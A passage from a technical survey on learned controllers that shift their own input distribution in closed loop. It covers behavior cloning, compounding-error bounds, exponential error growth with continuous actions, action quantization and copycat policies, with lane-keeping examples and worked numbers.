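# Closed-loop robustness of learned controllers under distribution shift caused by their own deployment

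## What does it mean for a controller to cause its own distribution shift?

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that takes in sensor data and returns a machine's next action, such as a steering angle for a car or a joint torque for a robot arm. Researchers call this function a policy. A policy runs in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the world and the changed world supplies the next input, whereas a photo classifier can label pictures without changing them. A policy can therefore lead its machine into situations that the training data never covered, even if it reproduces the recorded behaviour almost perfectly. Policy-induced distribution shift is the difference between the inputs in the training data and the inputs a policy meets because of its own actions.

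The observation is almost as old as neural-network driving. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small network, trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images, that steered a converted van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human's driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. His *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described the version he then built to imitate a person. Someone who steers down the middle of the road never produces a misaligned view, so he made 14 extra images from each camera frame by shifting and rotating it in software. Decades later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) met the same difficulty at the chip maker NVIDIA. They wrote in *End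 to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that with human driving data alone, the car will "slowly drift off the road".

### The loop in a lane-keeping car

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes a simulated car that travels at a constant 8.94 metres per second. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side when the car is centred. At each step, five times a second, a network receives an observation (a camera image) and outputs an action (a steering angle). The car then moves about 1.8 metres to a new state (its position and heading), and the camera takes the next image from there.

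Suppose the steering is wrong by one degree on a straight road. Ghalan and colleagues show that a steering error $\Delta\delta$ lasting $t$ seconds displaces the car sideways by $v^2 t^2 \Delta\delta / 2L$, where $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the wheelbase, here about 3 metres. The one-degree error moves the car less than a centimetre in one frame, but across the whole margin in 1.7 seconds.

The one-frame error still leaves the car pointing about 0.6 degrees away from the direction of the lane. If the network then steers exactly as a human would in a well-aligned car, the car drifts sideways at about 9 centimetres a second and leaves its lane after about seven seconds. In that time the network processes around 35 images, each taken from slightly further off centre. Whether it corrects the drift depends on what it learned about such views, and a recording of careful human driving contains few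 of them.

### Expected loss over whose states?

A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the task. The horizon $T$ is the number of decisions in a rollout, so a minute of driving at five decisions a second has a horizon of 300. The expert, written $\pi^*$, is the person or program whose behavior the policy should reproduce. Behavior cloning, the simplest way to do that, trains the policy by supervised learning on the expert's recorded data, with each observation as the input and the expert's action as the correct output.

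Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, wrote down the notation that much of the later theory uses. Let a policy $\pi$ act from the first step, and let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$. The average over the rollout is

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

Informally, $d_\pi$ is how often each kind of state turns up when we run the policy many times and pool all the states it visits. The human driver's distribution, $d_{\pi^*}$, is concentrated tightly around the lane centre, while the clone's, $d_\pi$, may be wider.

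Now let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the loss in state $s$, for instance the chance that the policy and the expert choose different actions there. Behavior cloning looks for the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the expected loss over the expert's states. Deployment incurs

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the expected loss over the policy's own states. The expressions differ by one subscript, but the second is a much harder thing to minimise. Any change to $\pi$ alters the losses and also alters the distribution over which one averages them. Ross and colleagues note that where the dynamics are unknown nobody can compute $d_\pi$; one can only sample it by letting the policy act.

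Machine learning usually relies on low error on held-out data to predict low error in use, which assumes that both sets of data are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.). A closed loop violates both parts of this assumption. The distribution differs because the held-out images come from the states the expert visited rather than those the controller visits. Independence fails because the image at step 40 depends on the actions at steps 1 to 39, so errors tend to occur in runs. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes another mismatch that exists even on an ordinary day. Engineers train on shuffled images from many trips and all kinds of weather, while a car on one trip probably meets only one kind of weather.

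A shift of this sort need not hurt. For a fixed policy, *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) writes the gap between deployment loss and training-distribution loss as

$$\int [d_{\text{dep}}(h) - d_E(h)]\,\ell_\pi(h)\,dh ,$$

where $h$ is the history available to the policy, $d_{\text{dep}}$ its frequency in deployment and $d_E$ its frequency under the expert. The integral can have either sign. A clone that spends more time than its teacher on easy stretches will do better in deployment than its training loss suggests. Damage requires that the histories which become more common are also the ones the policy imitates badly. In lane keeping this is close to automatic, since steering errors lead to off-centre views and off-centre views are scarce in the data.

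A policy's loss can fall even as its imitation of the expert gets worse. In a small worked example from the same work, a change in the mix of situations raised a fixed policy's divergence from the expert by 0.042 nats (a unit of information) but lowered its negative log-likelihood, a common training loss, by 0.065. The loss fell because the expert's own actions were more predictable in the new mix.

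Recent driving research still deals with this mismatch. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes a traffic simulation model that learns from logged histories and must then continue from its own outputs. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving planner through closed-loop rollouts so that the learning signal comes from $d_\pi$.

### Shift from inside and shift from outside

External shift is a change in inputs that would occur whatever the policy did, such as nightfall, fog, or a replacement camera. Strange inputs are external, rather than policy-induced, if they would still appear on the same drive with the human back at the wheel.

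Researchers use different terms to separate shift that a controller causes from shift that has other causes. Sinha and colleagues contrast externally shifting conditions with "ego-influenced" shifts, such as when engineers collect data from a delivery drone's slow, cautious flights and then let it fly aggressively. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes policy-induced shift from "uncertainty-induced" shift, which comes from disturbances, model errors and uncertain starting states and would occur even if the policy copied the expert perfectly.

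*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines distributional shift more narrowly, as a change in at least one of five mechanisms: the starting states, the way states produce observations, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics, or the rewards. It classes a mismatch in visited states as only an "observed effect". Under this definition, glare is a shift but the clone's drift towards the shoulder is not. The definition is useful because testers must say what changed. But it leaves no good name for the failure Pomerleau worried about, in which nothing in the world changes and the vehicle still ends up somewhere unfamiliar, so the wider usage seems worth keeping.

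Even an improvement to a controller can cause a policy-induced shift. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) considers a four-legged robot that walks among chairs using an obstacle detector and a planner. Engineers calibrate the detector on views from the robot's usual paths, which gives a statistical guarantee for those views. The calibrated detector then changes the plans, so the robot approaches the chairs from other angles and the guarantee no longer applies. In 100 simulated test rooms, a detector calibrated on the average over states exceeded its permitted rate of missed obstacles at every tolerance tested, while one calibrated on the worst state in each room stayed within it. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring, which counted a miss at any point in a trial and was therefore stricter than the average used to calibrate the first detector.

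External and policy-induced shift often occur together in practice. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) notes that low sun can hide lane markings, especially white and dashed ones. Suppose glare makes the example car's steering wrong by one degree for one frame, a fifth of a second. The next image is clear, but the heading error remains, and the following images show the road from positions that no human driver recorded. The brief external shift has started a policy-induced one that can last until the car leaves its lane. More glare in the training set would make the first error rarer, but it would do little to help the controller handle the later views unless the data also included recoveries.

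Road tests are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023) reports that on a full-size car, direct sun in the camera made an ordinary end-to-end policy overshoot around the lane centre, and that most human interventions came in the trials around 3 to 4 pm. The study ran three trials per policy and didn't separate the effect of the corrupted images from that of the off-centre views that followed. Outside conditions also affect production cars. *OpenLKA* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that strayed more than a metre to the right in heavy rain.

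*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) bounds how much the loop can amplify an outside change. If a change in the dynamics moves the next-state probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the state distribution under the same policy can move by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to 1 for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $198\varepsilon$. A one percent change per step could therefore move the state distribution by 1.98, where the maximum possible distance is 2. This is a worst case, and a policy that steers back towards familiar states may stay far below it.

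### How actions return as inputs

The most obvious way a controller shifts its own input distribution is by changing the physical state of the system, and no design choice removes this effect. For example, steering moves the car, and the car's position determines the next image.

A second route exists only if engineers give the policy its own past actions as inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of braking. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one very well in recorded data. When the clone brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and it keeps braking. ALVINN already had a similar input. One of its outputs indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the system fed that value back in with the next image. Pomerleau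 used random values early in training to stop the network from simply copying the previous value. Removing such inputs closes the route, but Spencer and colleagues point out that a policy often needs its past actions to behave smoothly.

A controller's actions can also affect its later inputs by changing how other people and machines behave. If the car drifts towards the next lane, the driver there may brake or move over, and the camera then records a scene partly caused by the drift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses the term "endogenous distribution shift" for cases where others change their behaviour because someone has changed the controller.

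### "Open loop" and "robust"

"Open loop" has several easily confused meanings in this literature. Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's outputs on recorded inputs, which those outputs cannot change. For example, one can play back a human's drive and compare steering angles. Open-loop execution means carrying out several planned actions without taking a new observation, as when the car computes a second of steering from one image and performs all five commands. Open-loop stability, a term from control theory, means that a disturbance dies away by itself when the machine has no feedback controller at work. The example car is not open-loop stable, because with the steering held straight, a heading error persists and the sideways offset keeps growing. These meanings are independent, so one can run an open-loop evaluation of a policy that never executes anything open loop.

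A controller is robust in closed loop if its performance stays acceptable over whole rollouts when something disturbs its inputs, the dynamics or the behaviour of other agents. A network whose steering changes by only one degree under glare looks robust frame by frame, but the car still leaves the lane if the change is in the same direction for 1.7 seconds. Disturbed dynamics can cause failure as quickly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose walking policy was trained with the arms fixed. With one arm out sideways, the body's tilt grew from 0.24 to 0.97 in two seconds and the robot fell.

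*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, separates static shifts, which testers set before the rollout begins, from runtime interventions, whose timing and form depend on what has happened so far. It describes static shifts as a test of generalization and interventions as a test of robustness, though its subtitle uses "robustness" for the whole benchmark. The definition used here covers both, because a lane-keeping car has to cope with fog that was there at the start and a lorry that cuts in halfway. Such a broad definition makes it easy to claim too much. Wibowo and colleagues ask researchers to state which change they tested whenever they claim robustness, since success under one kind of change is weak evidence about another. None of the studies they mapped had tested a change in how states produce observations, such as glare.

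## How fast do small errors grow once the controller acts on its own?

How fast errors grow depends first on whether the controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as brake, coast and accelerate, or outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle or joint torque. With a short list, total error grows at most with the square of the horizon, and much more slowly under some conditions. With continuous outputs, it can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the machine is stable without control.

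### Counting mistakes

A policy that chooses from a list either matches the expert at a given step or doesn't, so one can count its mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a mistake averaged over the expert's states, which is roughly what a test on held-out demonstrations measures. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a rollout. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that

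$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon ,$$

a result that Ross and colleagues restated the next year. The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake the policy passes through the same states as the expert, so the chance that it makes one at all is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the policy could end up anywhere, but a ruined rollout can't cost more than $T$. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

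Some tasks really are this bad. Take a clone that errs once in a thousand decisions while it is on the expert's path, and gets every decision wrong after its first error. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right].$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ this comes to about 4.9 mistakes. If errors did not feed back into later inputs, the same clone would make 0.1.

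| Horizon $T$ | Mistakes without feedback | Mistakes if the first is permanent | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 41.0 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. At short horizons the bound is about twice the true count, because it counts every step of a rollout that contains a mistake, while the first mistake comes, on average, about halfway through. At 1,000 steps growth slows, because a rollout can't contain more mistakes than steps.

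Mistakes don't have to be permanent to do this damage. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and takes its own previous output as input. The expected number of mistakes there is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 ,$$

which is the count one gets if every new error turns a wrong sequence back into a right one. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T = 100$ it gives 4.7. A lucky second error is so rare at this error rate that it hardly helps.

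### What recovery buys

A human driver whose car has drifted half a metre steers back within seconds. To put this into the theory, let the policy take one wrong action and then hand control to the expert for the rest of the rollout. The recovery constant $u$ is the largest extra cost that such a slip can cause, over every step and every state the policy reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_\pi ,\qquad \varepsilon_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)] .$$

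The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the rollout. A replacement changes the expected cost only when the two would act differently at that step, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the changes from all $T$ replacements gives the bound.

On a wide, empty road, $u$ may equal the cost of a few steps. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin every step that follows, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the growth is again quadratic in $T$. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, because there are no further disagreements once the expert takes over.

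The bound depends on $\varepsilon_\pi$, the error rate on the policy's own states, which behavior cloning does not control. In the example with permanent mistakes, $u$ is 1, but the clone errs on 4.9 percent of the states it visits, 49 times the rate on the expert's states, so the bound is 4.9 mistakes, as before. Reducing $\varepsilon_\pi$ requires something beyond behavior cloning, such as the DAgger algorithm, in which the expert labels the states that the policy reached.

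Spencer and colleagues restate the $T^2\varepsilon$ theorem, replacing the expert's state distribution with the learner's. Their version is still true, since $u$ can never exceed $T$, but it no longer applies to a policy tested only on demonstrations.

### Three regimes

Behavior cloning often works well in practice, so the quadratic worst case can't be typical. Spencer and colleagues try to identify when it occurs. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the kind of policy being trained rather than from a shortage of recordings.

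In the "easy" regime, the policy class contains the expert, a condition called realizability. Enough data then drives $\varepsilon$ to zero, so no error remains to compound. The condition can fail in ordinary situations, such as when a driver checks a mirror that the cameras don't show, because no function of the camera images can then reproduce the driver's choices.

The "Goldilocks" regime drops realizability but requires the expert to visit, at least occasionally, every state that the clone visits. Formally, no state may be more than $B$ times as frequent under the clone as under the expert. The clone's error on its own states is then at most $B\varepsilon$, and putting this into the recovery bound gives

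$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TBu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

With $T = 300$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 5$ and $B = 10$, the extra cost is at most 15, compared with 90 under the general bound. When $Bu$ exceeds the horizon $T$, the coverage condition does not improve on the general bound.

In the "hard" regime, the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, and the clone reaches states the expert never visits, which makes $B$ infinite. The recordings don't show how to act in those states. Spencer and colleagues conclude that error growth of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can query the expert again.

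"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" speculates that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime. This is hard to check. A car's inputs are images, for example, and the ratio between how often the learner and the expert see a given image could be finite but still far too large to help. The paper's finding about benchmarks is firmer. Plain behavior cloning solved the tasks then standard in imitation-learning research, which puts them in the easy regime, so good scores on them were poor evidence that a method could cope with compounding errors.

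### Can the horizon drop out altogether?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that it can, for policies trained with the logarithmic loss. For each recorded action $a$ in state $s$, this loss is $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$, which is large when the policy gave the expert's action a low probability. Language models are trained with the same loss. Its sum over a recording measures how probable the policy makes the whole sequence of actions, so the analysis also works with whole rollouts.

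A simplified case shows why the error bound can be independent of the horizon. Suppose the class $\Pi$ is a finite set of deterministic policies that includes the expert. A policy that departs from the expert at least once in a fraction $p$ of rollouts agrees with all $n$ recordings with probability only $(1-p)^n$. Any policy that still fits after $n$ recordings therefore probably departs from the expert in no more than about $\log|\Pi|/n$ of rollouts, regardless of rollout length.

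It also doesn't matter whose rollouts one counts. Until the first disagreement, clone and expert are in the same states, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. That removes the step in which the older proofs pay for moving from the expert's distribution to the clone's. If the total reward of a rollout always lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

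$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The formula has no $T$ in it.

This is compatible with the $T^2\varepsilon$ theorem, which holds the error per step fixed while the horizon grows. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the error per step roughly halves if each recording is twice as long and the number of recordings stays the same. The clone with permanent mistakes would then go from 4.9 mistakes over 100 steps to 9.7 over 200, instead of the 18.8 it would make if the error per step stayed fixed. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. The shortfall is independent of the horizon only if the total reward stays bounded, as when a task gives a single reward for success.

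Avoiding a quadratic dependence on $T$ requires three assumptions. The expert must be in the policy class, as in the easy regime. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, because a separate policy for each step makes $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $T$ and brings back the quadratic dependence. The expert must also be deterministic. If it acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$ when each step has its own reward, even for algorithms that can query the expert during training.

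When the best policy in the class still disagrees with the expert on a fixed fraction of steps, the standard cloning bound again depends on the horizon. Foster and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that some policy in the class closely matches the expert's distribution over entire rollouts, which is a much stronger condition than matching the expert on most steps.

The bound shows how the need for data changes with the horizon, but its numbers are also no guide to how much data to collect. A tiny policy with 100 parameters, each stored in eight bits, gives $\log|\Pi| \approx 555$. With $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would take about 45,000 demonstrations.

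Foster and colleagues tested that prediction on several tasks, including a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider. They first trained an expert network by reinforcement learning, then trained imitators of the same architecture on its rollouts and scaled the rewards so that longer runs weren't worth more. The imitators' shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon on either task. It did grow on a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, where the expert network also became more complex as the strings got longer. These results fit the theory well, but sharing an architecture guaranteed that the imitators could represent the expert's policy, and there is no such guarantee when the expert is a human driver.

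### Continuous actions need a different measure

A steering angle of 3.01 degrees where the expert chose 3.00 is harmless, but the all-or-nothing loss counts it as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this problem precise with a simple example in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A function whose slope never exceeds 1 can be learned to within about $1/n$ from $n$ noise-free samples, but in the worst case the probability that a prediction is not exactly right is still 1, however large $n$ is. This makes $\varepsilon = 1$, so the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless.

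So for continuous actions one has to measure the size of the errors and ask what the machine does with them. Control theorists describe a forgiving machine by exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Let the next state be $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t)$, where $u_t$ is now the action, and compare two runs with different starting states and different actions. The system has the property if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, always,

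$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

The difference in starting states shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ each step, and so does the effect of each past difference in actions. A steady action error of size $e$ can therefore push the runs at most $Ce/(1-\rho)$ apart, plus whatever remains of the initial difference.

This property can hold for the machine alone, which is then called open-loop stable, or for the machine with a policy steering it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe it as the continuous counterpart of being able to recover from a mistake. They also point out that it is less unusual than it sounds. Many robot arms take target positions as actions and use a fast low-level controller to reach them, which makes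 the system the learned policy controls open-loop stable.

### A clone that looks accurate and diverges

Consider a machine with a single state variable, say its distance from a target, that follows

$$x' = 1.2x + u ,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. Left alone, a deviation grows by 20 percent a step. The expert applies $u = -0.5x$, so that $x' = 0.7x$ and deviations die out quickly. Suppose the clone has learned $u = -0.1x$.

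The clone appears very accurate on the expert's data. In a demonstration that starts at $x = 0.01$, its action is off by 0.004 at the first step, and this error shrinks by 30 percent per step along with the state, averaging about 0.0003 over 50 steps. When the clone is in control, however, the state follows $x' = 1.1x$. After 50 steps the deviation has grown about 117-fold, to 1.17, whereas under the expert it would be too small to measure.

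A small change in gain can turn shrinking deviations into growing ones. With a gain of $-0.21$, deviations shrink by one percent a step, and with $-0.19$ they grow by one percent. At $x = 0.01$ the two policies' actions differ by 0.0002, so they would be hard to tell apart on a validation set.

The stability of the expert's loop doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues explain that the clone's errors act as disturbances to that loop, and a stable loop guarantees bounded deviations only if the disturbances are bounded. Here the disturbance is $0.4x$, which grows with the deviation it causes.

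What would help is stability of the clone's own loop. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in this case the extra cost is at most

$$\frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}$$

times the total action error on the expert's states, where $L$ limits how strongly the clone reacts to a change in state and the cost changes no faster than the state and action do. For a clone with gain $-0.45$ the multiplier is 9.8 at any horizon. The trouble is that nobody can check the condition from demonstrations alone if the machine's dynamics are unknown.

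The example is a little unfair because the machine diverges by itself, and a straight-line fit to clean recordings would have given the gain of $-0.5$ exactly.

### Exponential growth in stable systems

Simchowitz and colleagues remove both objections. They construct a family of control problems in which the machine is stable on its own and also with its expert in charge, and in which the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic. Some learning algorithm can reach an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's states from $n$ demonstrations. Yet for any algorithm that returns what they call a simple policy, at least one problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

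$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; c\},$$

where $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The ceiling $c$ is there because the costs themselves are bounded.

The proof rests on two machines that look identical in the recordings and need opposite treatment. Setting the free parameter of the construction to 0.2 gives the following pair, with state $(p,q)$ and action $(u_p,u_q)$:

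$$\text{System 1:}\quad p' = 1.2p+0.3q+u_p,\qquad q' = -0.3p+0.6q+u_q$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad p' = -0.95p+0.3q+u_p,\qquad q' = 0.6q+u_q$$

Both systems are stable without control. Each has an expert that sends $p$ to zero in one step and lets $q$ shrink by a factor of 0.6. In the demonstrations that start near the resting point, $p$ starts at zero and stays there. These demonstrations therefore show both experts responding to a displacement in $q$ with $u_p = -0.3q$, but not how either would respond to a displacement in $p$.

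The learner must still choose some response to $p$. Near the origin, a smooth policy that copies the recorded behavior has the form $u_p = ap - 0.3q$, where $a$ is a constant. Each step then multiplies the deviation in $p$ by $1.2+a$ in System 1 and by $-0.95+a$ in System 2. System 1 is stable only if $a$ is between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$, and System 2 only if $a$ is between $-0.05$ and $1.95$, so no value stabilizes both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, deviations grow by 7.5 percent per step in both systems, or about 37-fold in 50 steps.

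Taking no action would have been safe in both systems. In System 1, the coupling between $p$ and $q$ keeps $p$ from growing, and the copied action $-0.3q$ cancels that coupling. A learner could avoid copying this action, but it would then make an error of fixed size on states the expert visits often, which is why the bound has a ceiling.

Something must also push $p$ away from zero initially, so Simchowitz and colleagues start half of all rollouts in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly from finitely many samples. The leftover error, of size about $\varepsilon_n$, displaces $p$ at the first step, and the unstable loop then amplifies the displacement. The curve also rules out the straight-line fit that would have kept the one-variable clone from failing.

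In an experiment using the construction, training a standard network by behavior cloning lowered its validation loss but raised its rollout error. Taking random actions, or none at all, gave larger errors at first but ended up with smaller errors than every learned policy that took a new observation before each action.

### Which policies the bound covers

A simple policy, as Simchowitz and colleagues define it, has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. This definition includes smooth deterministic networks and the common Gaussian policies with fixed variance. The bound applies to any training method that doesn't interact with the machine, whether it uses behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning with a known cost, or inference of the expert's goals.

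A one-variable version shows why the restrictions are needed. Let $x' = \xi\rho x + u$, where $\rho$ is now a known number above 1 and the sign $\xi$ is unknown. A smooth deterministic response $u = kx$ must fail for one of the signs. But a policy that alternates between $-\rho x$ and $+\rho x$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps for either sign. With $\rho = 1.2$, the deviation grows 2.4-fold for one step in the worst case. A policy with memory can do better still by inferring the sign from the result of its first action.

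Choosing between the two responses by coin flip also usually works. Each flip has an even chance of ending the deviation, but in a rare run of unlucky flips the deviation multiplies by 2.4 every step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a correspondingly weaker lower bound for a broad class of smooth random policies. Growth is still exponential at first, but it stops at a level that shrinks with more data, though more slowly than the training error does. The bound uses a performance measure that gives extra weight to rare large failures.

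These loopholes help explain why robotics researchers do well with elaborate policies, including those that carry out several actions per observation, even where the expert's behavior is simple. They no longer work once the machine may be unstable on its own, even if the expert keeps it stable. For such machines, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\min\{2^{T}\varepsilon_n, 1\}$ for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, whatever policy it produces, including one that uses memory, randomness or abrupt switching. Since $2^{20}$ is about a million, twenty steps can be enough to turn a negligible error into a complete failure. The construction needs many state variables, at least 43 for a horizon of 100, because tricks like the alternating policy still work in low dimensions.

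The proofs of exponential growth depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. With an accurate model, the learner could discard every policy that fails to stabilize the machine. Engineers know much more about how a car responds to its steering wheel than about how a cloth or a pile of parts responds to a gripper, so the threat is probably more serious in manipulation than in lane keeping. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also remove the threat. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used has continuous actions, yet the policies trained by imitation to control it got no worse over longer horizons. Exponential growth is possible when demonstrations don't exclude it, but these results don't show that it is likely.

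### Why the discrete and continuous results agree

Foster and colleagues' argument from rollouts to rewards requires the clone to take exactly the expert's actions throughout most rollouts, but it doesn't require the actions to be discrete. Training can achieve this exact match when the clone chooses from a list of three actions, but not when actions are real numbers, because a smooth network will be slightly off at almost every step.

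Many robot systems sit between the two cases, because they cut each continuous action into bins and predict a bin as a language model predicts a word. Engineers call this action quantization. It makes exact agreement possible again, at the price of a rounding error $\varepsilon_q$ at every step, and Simchowitz and colleagues warned that this rounding error could itself compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out when it doesn't. For an expert that acts partly at random, the clone's shortfall is at most a constant times

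$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + T^2\varepsilon_q ,$$

provided that the policy class contains the binned expert, that the machine is open-loop stable in a version of the sense above that allows for noise, and that the policies satisfy a condition called total variation continuity.

This last condition explains most of the apparent conflict. Roughly, it requires that the policy be very likely to take the same action in any two states that are close together. A slightly displaced clone then usually acts as though it were still on the expert's path, and the machine's own stability makes the displacement fade. In the exponential examples, by contrast, a response like $u = ap$ changes a little with every change in state, and that small, certain reaction drives the loop. Cao and Xie show that limiting the slope of the response is not enough to stop the growth.

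A Gaussian policy with fixed noise meets the continuity condition but is still among the simple policies that provably fail. These facts are consistent because, when the expert is deterministic, the noise counts as error on the expert's own states, so the upper bound never becomes small. Reducing the noise makes the policy more sensitive to displacement, which weakens the guarantee again.

A deterministic expert can't satisfy the condition as stated unless its action is constant over whole regions of states. Binning lets it satisfy a looser version, because a rounded action changes by at most a few bins until the state has moved some distance. If action errors can displace the state by at most $g$ times their size, and the expert's reaction is at most $L$ times the displacement, the $T^2$ term disappears from Cao and Xie's bound only when $gL$ is below 1. In System 1, a steady action error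 can displace the state by 50 times its size, and the expert reacts with a gain above 1, so $gL$ exceeds 50. The exponential construction therefore falls outside the conditions under which binning is safe.

Even under good conditions, the rounding term can be large. Dividing the action range from $-1$ to 1 into 256 equal bins gives $\varepsilon_q \approx 0.004$. Over 100 steps, $T^2\varepsilon_q$ is about 39, while the total reward can't exceed 100. Cao and Xie prove that no offline method of the usual kind can beat a constant times $T\varepsilon_q$, where $T\varepsilon_q$ is about 0.4 in this example. More demonstrations don't lower this bound. The actual value for ordinary binned cloning could be anywhere between these figures.

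The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn their action codes from data instead of spacing them evenly, and these codes can have a tiny average rounding error on the expert's actions but large errors elsewhere. Cao and Xie construct a stable machine with a smooth expert for which such codes make the lost reward proportional to the horizon, even with unlimited data. Evenly spaced bins limit the rounding error everywhere. Cao and Xie also mention a 2025 robot system in which binning the frequency components of a motion outperformed learned codes. That result agrees with the theory, but a single comparison could have other explanations.

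## Why do some controllers end up following their own past behavior?

Some policies fail in closed loop because they have learned to repeat the previous action. Suppose a driver changes pedal on average once every 20 steps. The rule "repeat the last action" is then right on 95 percent of the recorded steps. But when the policy drives, the last action is its own, so it keeps whichever pedal it began with and never starts a parked car or stops a moving one. Now suppose another policy chooses the pedal based on the road but presses the wrong one on a random 7 percent of steps. It would score lower on the recording, but it would probably reach its destination, though the ride would be jerky.

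Partial copying is harder to notice. At each stop, the recording contains only one step where the light is red and the driver's last action was the throttle, because by the next step the driver is braking. Suppose a clone switches pedals with probability one fifth when it should, and is right on every other step. It matches the driver on 96 percent of the recorded steps. On the road, it keeps pressing the throttle at a red light until it happens to brake, on average four steps late. At five decisions a second and 8.94 metres per second, the car travels about 7 metres further than it should. A deterministic clone might not brake at all, since its inputs barely change from one step to the next.

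### How a network recovers its last action

Leaving the last action out of the inputs doesn't help if other inputs reveal it. A drop in a car's speed shows that someone was braking. Two consecutive images show how far the car moved, and a third shows whether it is slowing down. If a robot arm's actions are target positions, its measured joint positions a moment later are close to the last action.

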